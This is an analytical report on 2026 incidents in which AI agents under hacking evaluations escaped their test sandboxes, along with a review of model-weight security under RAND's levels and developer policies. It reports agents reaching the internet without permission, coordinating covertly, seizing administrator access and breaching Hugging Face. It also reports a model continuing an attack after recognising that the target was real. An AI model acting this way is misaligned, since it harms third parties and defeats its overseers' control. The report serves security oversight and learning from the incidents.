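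Griffin and Metz wrote that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all involved Irregular, shortly after mentioning an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That attack came from a test that OpenAI ran itself, without Irregular. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies, also did not involve Irregular.

| Test | Date | What was wrong | Time unnoticed | Who noticed |
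|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | Machines were online, and one fictional name matched a real one | 12 to 16 weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Not given | The same two faults | Unknown | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Meta, with Irregular | Not given | Machines were online | Unknown | Irregular, which told Meta |
| Google, with Irregular | May | The same two faults | Two to three months | Accounts differ |
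| OpenAI's own test (Hugging Face) | July, with warnings from May | Staff did not stop the tests after early warnings | Staff saw signs in May, but OpenAI linked them to the attack only on 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, separately |
| AISI | 25 July | Internet was on deliberately, without clear rules for using it | Three days | AISI |

Irregular's spokesperson called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and Google's case appears to involve the same issue. The four cases therefore provide little more evidence about Irregular than a single lapse would.

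Each developer could also have checked the environment itself. Probably none of them found the open connection, since Irregular would presumably have closed it for the others if any customer had. Because all four share this failure, it does not show which of them is the most careful, but it is a reason to think the group more careless. It suggests that leading developers normally relied on a supplier to isolate some of their riskiest tests.

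Irregular, the supplier, seems to have learned of the problem from Anthropic, its customer, which notified it on 27 July. Anthropic wrote that neither company had known about the open connection. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Anthropic had searched its records because of an unrelated attack, and without that search, three other developers' incidents might have stayed hidden.

### How the Google case became public

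Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any other clients, though it had apparently already told one of them, Google. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* dates that warning to the end of July. According to the Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google said that it detected the incidents in July. Both accounts could be true if Google searched its records after the warning, but the detection would be evidence of good monitoring only if Google made it without a warning.

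Google told the three companies but made no public announcement until The Wall Street Journal reported the story. According to Qazinform, Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. That argument is reasonable for Gemini but poor for the test environment, because the connection was open in both Google's and Anthropic's tests and other developers could have used the warning.

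Irregular later published its own account of the failures. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that the account had no dates, no named owners for the repairs and no criteria for verifying them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, the models had no direct internet access and got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, according to OpenAI (2026). The flaw itself is weak evidence about OpenAI's rigor. Events in the weeks before the attack are more informative, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe them in some detail.

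- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands) reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity crashed an internal server, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it.
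- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after making repairs.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its tests with the attack, which Hugging Face had already detected and made public.

OpenAI therefore had one warning more than six weeks before the attack and another two weeks before it. The people in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, so they approved repairs for a smaller problem than the one they had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interpreted the report as showing that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

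The 27 June decision resembles Microsoft's dismissal of the alert about its storage link. OpenAI's staff had a better excuse, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But that problem was predictable, which is a good reason to decide before a test starts what activity will end it.

OpenAI had also given many research workloads the same login for an internal server, which weakened the separation between agents that were meant to work alone. It had not turned on automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning for these tests, though it used such monitoring for most of its internal coding agents. The filters that block hacking had to be off for the tests to measure anything, but monitoring would not have interfered. In this respect OpenAI watched routine programming more closely than its hacking tests, which is the opposite of what the separate-controls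 explanation predicts.

Almost all of this information comes from OpenAI, which deserves credit for publishing it. The company commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The May and June warnings came before those dates, so the review could not check OpenAI's explanation of why nobody acted on them.

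### Ordinary error and new behaviour

Some of what happened is evidence about the models rather than about the companies' routine work. At OpenAI, agents combined their efforts across separate tests and found flaws that no human had reported. At Anthropic, the oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after writing that the target was real, while an internal research model stopped. Google said that Gemini stopped too. The severity of the outcome is therefore a poor measure of the company's error. Google's and Anthropic's tests had the same faults, and the harm differed partly because the models behaved differently once they were online.

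A developer that sells a model has an interest in where blame falls, and may prefer to blame an incident on a configuration error, especially a supplier's, than on the model. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By the end of August it described them as a failure of operational security together with two problems in the models' behaviour, which seems more balanced.

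Faulty tasks were another ordinary problem, and they made the new behaviour more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack were among those 198. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been possible but very hard. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude turned to real systems after having trouble reaching its simulated target. Checking that a test can be completed is basic quality control, and Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do it.

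Anthropic found similar faults in its training environments. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and misconfigurations. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. Microsoft had made the same mistake with an ordinary storage link, and OpenAI had made a similar one with its June alert. This recurrence moderately supports the common-cause explanation, as does the pressure to work quickly that Anthropic described.

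Commercial haste can't be the whole cause, though. AISI has no model to sell, yet on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began a test with internet access enabled and didn't tell the agents clearly how they could use it. Models from OpenAI and another developer then took actions outside the test's scope. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI had made a mistake in planning the test, but its monitoring limited the damage in a way that monitoring by Irregular and its customers had not.

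The incidents are weaker evidence of how well the companies protect model weights. Anthropic said its tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to sensitive internal systems or customer data, the kind of separate control a company should have. OpenAI's position was worse, because on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of its internal research clusters. OpenAI said the episode had not affected customer data or its products.

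### What the companies changed

Anthropic's largest security effort began before the company knew about any of these incidents. In early April it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security. The company's stated reasons were its growing use of agents and the likelihood that capable attackers would want Mythos, not the previous month's publishing mistakes. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

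Such a transfer is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to put security ahead of new products for a time. But the company wrote that the work had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. As part of the effort, Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but its supplier's test machines were online during the same months.

After finding the incidents, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and added protections before resuming them. An automatic filter now blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the models offline by default, check that they are offline before each evaluation, state what is off limits and monitor the test as it runs.

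OpenAI removed the vulnerable server from the affected research environment and began putting high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and evaluation where they use tools. It also paused some training of models intended for release and promised to review how it works with outside testers.

The other responses were less specific. Google said it had worked with its testing partner to adjust their procedures, and Meta promised a full retrospective. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems and would publish a paper on good practice, without giving a date.

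The early evidence on whether the repairs worked came from the companies. Anthropic searched recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. It also found various misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a compromise outside the sandbox, but Anthropic was still correcting them at the end of August. It also planned an independent review by METR.

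OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring. On 27 June, an alert reached staff and they let the test continue, so detection was not the main gap. Under a new rule that addresses this more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The June alert was not false, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as serious enough.

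## Direct evidence on how model weights are protected

In the 2026 tests, developers failed to keep models inside their sandboxes. Some of the same network barriers help protect model weights from theft, but developers can also give the weights protections that websites and test machines never get. RAND has set out the protections needed against each class of attacker, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each described part of what they do. These descriptions are better evidence of what the companies intended than of what they achieved.

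### RAND's five levels

For its 2024 report on securing weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. With their help, its researchers scored how feasible each of the 38 ways of stealing weights was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic security. RAND then used the scores to assign each defence to the lowest security level at which it would be needed. For example, eight of the 38 are feasible only for one or both of the two strongest classes, so defences against them belong at the top two levels.

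| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections added for the weights | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used them | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Storage only on servers, tracking of copies, physical security keys for sensitive actions | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage on dedicated machines, a restricted interface, approval by more than one person | 2 |
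| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the weights are in use | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access, verified hardware | 8 |

The number of layers rises with the attacker's strength because stronger attackers know more unpublished, unpatched software flaws. An attacker with two such flaws might get through one or two layers, but a state with 50 could get through several.

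RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that existing products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It offered the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a certification standard.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the third level's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. But they overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run basic infrastructure is important, because security teams need it to see what is happening and to make their other protections work. This supports the common-cause explanation, since that infrastructure includes the kinds of logins, settings and logs that failed in the public lapses.

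### Which thefts begin with an ordinary lapse

RAND groups its 38 routes for stealing model weights by technique. Sorting them instead by how the theft begins gives a rough idea of how much ordinary carelessness matters, though a few could reasonably go in a different row.

| How the theft begins | Routes | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| With an ordinary lapse | 6 | Software that nobody updated, weak passwords, exposed credentials, wrong settings, forgotten copies, a neglected alternative login |
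| Sometimes with one | 6 | Tricking an employee, spreading from one account to others, flaws with incomplete repairs, existing flaws in AI software, suppliers' services and equipment, suppliers who hold information |
| Usually without one | 26 | Unpublished software flaws, hidden backdoors, signals that leak from hardware, physical break-ins, bribery, extortion |

Most of the routes don't depend on an ordinary security lapse, as the separate-controls explanation would suggest. An attacker may not even need to enter the company's systems. Researchers have recovered a small part of the weights of several OpenAI models, the tables that turn words into numbers, by sending requests as customers do.

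But counting routes gives a leaked password the same weight as a military takeover, and only the leaked password is available to a hobbyist. Attackers also combine routes. RAND describes how thieves broke into the password manager LastPass by starting with an employee's personal computer, where a media program was missing a security update more than two years old. The thieves installed software that recorded the employee's typing, then used a captured password to reach sensitive company material. At the Sands casino company, hackers broke into a poorly protected test server and found a senior engineer's login there.

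RAND lists Microsoft's link to 38 terabytes of storage among its examples of configuration errors. It also cites a common misconfiguration that left databases open without a password. In 2017 criminals broke into nearly 23,000 of these databases and demanded ransoms. Criminals had therefore been exploiting this kind of mistake for years before DeepSeek made it.

### Which protections would survive a lapse

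Microsoft's link exposed an entire storage account, including employees' passwords, and DeepSeek's database exposed logs containing software keys. Suppose a developer made the same mistakes but had the main protections that RAND recommends for weights.

The developer would first need to know where all its weights were. Training produces saved versions called checkpoints, and researchers may make temporary copies for experiments and forget to delete them. If the weights are only in a central store, a link like Microsoft's exposes files that should be private but no weights. Keeping weights in one place is also the protection that an ordinary lapse can most easily defeat, because one forgotten checkpoint in the exposed account would leak them however well the company guarded the main copy.

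Narrow access would limit what a thief could do with a stolen login. Employees would reach the weights only through a small program with no command for copying the file. A password from a backup like Microsoft's would then usually unlock an account that cannot reach the weights, and a physical security key would stop the thief from using the password alone. Keys like the ones DeepSeek exposed are harder to protect this way, because software uses them without a person present. A key belonging to the program that loads the weights could be as useful to a thief as the weights, unless the company accepts it only from particular machines.

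RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a severe cut unnecessary or impractical.

Approval by two people works roughly as follows:

1. An engineer asks for access to the weights and explains why.
2. A second authorised person reviews the request and approves or refuses it.
3. The system grants access for a limited time and records what the engineer does.

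When access requires two people's approval, one leaked password or one dishonest employee is not enough. The protection fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if an attacker controls the login system. Storm-0558 used a signing key to forge logins to Microsoft's email service, and an attacker who can do that could impersonate both people. Emergency access is another weakness. Experts told RAND that even well-defended organisations may let a few people in operations or legal departments bypass the normal controls.

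Limits on outgoing data restrict how much can leave the secure environment, regardless of who requests it. In a hypothetical example, a model's weights take up two terabytes, and a connection carrying ten gigabits per second could send them out in about 27 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Customers could still use the model, because the limit would allow about 86 gigabytes a day, and a million replies of 1,000 words each would take up about six.

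Such a limit would hold after either lapse unless the exposed passwords or keys let the thief change it, so RAND recommends building it into hardware at the fourth level. Some of RAND's experts considered the idea extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would be ineffective and would disrupt legitimate work. The limit also does little to protect short research secrets.

Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but a server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip:

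1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate system.
2. The chip sends that system a signed statement of exactly which program it is running.
3. The system releases the key only if the program is an approved one.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which even the machine's administrator cannot read.

With this protection, someone who found the stored weights through a link like Microsoft's would get only an unreadable file. The protection would fail if the same exposed account held the decryption key, and Microsoft's backups did contain secret keys. A flaw in the approved program could also expose the weights. RAND's experts strongly supported confidential computing as the next step, but RAND did not consider it ready for general use in mid-2024. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* likewise describes it as promising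 but in need of more research and investment.

### What Anthropic promised, and against whom

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases security requirements on a model's capabilities. Under the May 2025 version, a model that reaches a specified capability threshold must have the protections of a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, that month.

In its announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, covering an attack from first entry through movement inside the network to removal of the weights. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits the flow of data out of the environments where it keeps the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. In a longer report, Anthropic said its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

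The controls mainly address sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. The 2025 policy listed criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, along with state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out several others:

- states that carry out targeted operations with new methods
- insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced
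- other sophisticated insiders, a category that covers people with authorised access to the systems that process the weights

The exclusion of all sophisticated insiders was new. Before 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision, but it matters because people with authorised access could steal weights most easily. Linwei Ding, who stole research secrets from Google, was an employee. If someone in his position at Anthropic had been authorised to use the systems that process the weights, the standard would not have covered the theft.

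The similar numbering of ASL-3 and RAND's third security level is misleading, because a company could fully meet Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 standard and still fall short of RAND's third level. That level should stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached only the second level.

Anthropic narrowed its promise in the same month the promise took effect, which does not look good. But it stated the exclusions publicly, and a promise to stop every insider would have been hard to believe. It replaced this version of the policy in February 2026. Two months later it moved engineers to security work, which suggests it did not think its existing defences were strong enough for Mythos.

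### What OpenAI required for GPT-6 Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August during the development of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for model weights. It said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI took these steps because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities. It released Astra in September 2026.

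Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described some of the work:

- Programs that run code written by a model need stronger isolation from other systems.
- A break-in at one program or supporting service should not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks.
- OpenAI had removed shared services that might be vulnerable.
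- It had also reduced standing privileges, the permissions that an account has all the time and not only when it needs them.

Many Astra programs were still paused. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, adds that OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened access to them. Encryption addresses the risk from forgotten copies, because a stray checkpoint is much less useful to a thief who lacks the key. The company also says it restricts outgoing data, has dedicated systems to detect the removal of weights, and runs a programme to identify risky insiders. It does not say how many people can reach the weights, whether access requires two people, or whether the weights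 stay encrypted while the model is running. The card's section on security controls also names no class of attacker, so outsiders cannot match the protections to one of RAND's levels.

The pause is better evidence than the list of controls, because OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused great cost and delay, which a company is unlikely to accept just for appearances. But the pause also shows that some work on Astra had been done under weaker controls, so OpenAI added part of the special protection after it already had a model that needed it. OpenAI also found ordinary faults, such as unnecessary shared services and standing privileges, in the environment where it trains and tests its most capable models.

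In *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI said that changes to its deployed code needed approval from several people, and that an automated system usually enforced the correct settings several times a day. A check like that should catch a database opened to the internet, as DeepSeek's was. It might miss a link like Microsoft's, because the storage account's settings showed the account as private. OpenAI also said that research sometimes required exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate. Readers of this description would not have expected many of OpenAI's research programs to be sharing one login for an internal server in July 2026.

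Models like Astra may also make RAND's levels out of date. RAND reported in 2024 that a single unpublished software flaw could cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so most criminals could not afford many of them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found several such flaws in a well-protected operating system and built a working attack within 12 hours. The testing company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, up from 34 for an earlier model, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also restricts who can use Astra's advanced hacking abilities. If similar abilities spread, though, criminal groups could start to resemble the attackers that RAND designed its fourth level to stop.

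These protections don't matter for weights that a company publishes, as DeepSeek does, but the company still has to protect the files from tampering.

### What outsiders have checked

The two paragraphs on security controls in OpenAI's system card for Astra cite no outside test. They mention continuous automated testing of the network's boundaries, which OpenAI appears to run itself. An internal safeguards report contains more detail, and OpenAI's own advisory group and leaders used it to decide that the protections were sufficient. OpenAI did use outside testers for several other parts of Astra's safety work. Irregular measured its hacking ability, another organisation tested its biological safeguards, and four private companies tried to make it answer forbidden requests.

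A full account of the defences would help an attacker plan, so companies have good reason to keep such details private. But inspectors could examine the system in confidence and publish only which class of attacker it would probably stop, so that outsiders would not have to rely on the company's word.

The SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates that software companies show their customers give only limited evidence of how well model weights are protected. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines controls that the company has described, sometimes over several months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the company has a system for managing security risks in the parts of its business that it chooses to include. These checks can reveal that nobody reviews employees' permissions or follows up on alerts, so they are useful evidence of operational rigor. But neither specifies which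 class of attacker the company must withstand, and a certificate for the customer product may not cover the machines used to train models.

RAND includes outside standards in its levels, but only as one requirement among many. The third level requires compliance with the rules that US government contractors follow for sensitive unclassified information. The fourth adds the strictest US requirements for government cloud services, and the fifth requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence. OpenAI has listed AI-specific audit programmes among the measures that future models will need.

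The most convincing check would be an attempt to steal the weights. RAND's third level includes a well-funded outside team that tests what an insider could do, with access to the company's designs and code. Its fourth level adds automated and manual attempts to take the weights out. If such a team started with an ordinary employee's login and failed to reach the weights, that would be much stronger evidence that the weights have separate controls than any published list of those controls.

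The closest public evidence is mixed and comes from intrusions that nobody designed as a full test of weight security. The leaked key that Wiz found gave access to private models at one AI company. Anthropic says the researchers who reportedly entered its internal systems did not reach the weights. OpenAI has not said how close its agents came to any weights when they got into a research cluster in July 2026.

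RAND didn't inspect any companies. It reported that its experts generally thought many organisations already had many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Its 2026 report on research secrets is no more definite, saying that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

### How separate the protections are

The best argument for separate controls is that a company can design them assuming everything outside them has failed. Limits on outgoing data do not depend on the blog being secure, and a restricted interface works even when a thief has an employee's laptop. Separate controls also suit weights better than research secrets, which, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a company generally cannot isolate as a single file.

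But this works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of two layers. If the layers have nothing in common, the chance of getting through both is 1%. If half of that 10% instead comes from taking over a login system that both layers use, the chance rises to about 5%, because the takeover defeats both layers at once. Adding two more layers that use the same login system would leave it at about 5%, whereas four independent layers would reduce it to 0.01%.

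Single sign-on, which lets employees reach many services through one login, is normally good practice. RAND includes it in its first security level because one well-run system is safer than dozens of neglected ones. But a serious fault in that system could affect the website, the staff chat and the controls around the weights at the same time. Microsoft's signing key gave similarly broad access within its email service.

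Staff also connect the protected environment to the outside. The engineers who maintain it read email, install software and work from home, and the thieves at LastPass got in through such an employee. Engineers also have to fix urgent problems, which may mean connecting something to a network that should stay isolated. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks, which should have no internet connection, found about 300 unintended communications a year. If this happens on networks built for government secrets, a company that has to keep its models available to customers can expect it too.

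Suppliers connect the layers in ways that are harder for the developer to see. At the third level, RAND wants suppliers to be as secure as the developer, and it counts air conditioning as part of the supply chain that a developer should monitor. Including it is reasonable because the hackers who stole customers' data from the retailer Target first broke into its heating and ventilation contractor. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company also depends on that company's administrators, and the company may be a competitor. Confidential computing could reduce this dependence by keeping the weights unreadable to whoever runs the machines, but the developer would still have to trust the chipmaker.
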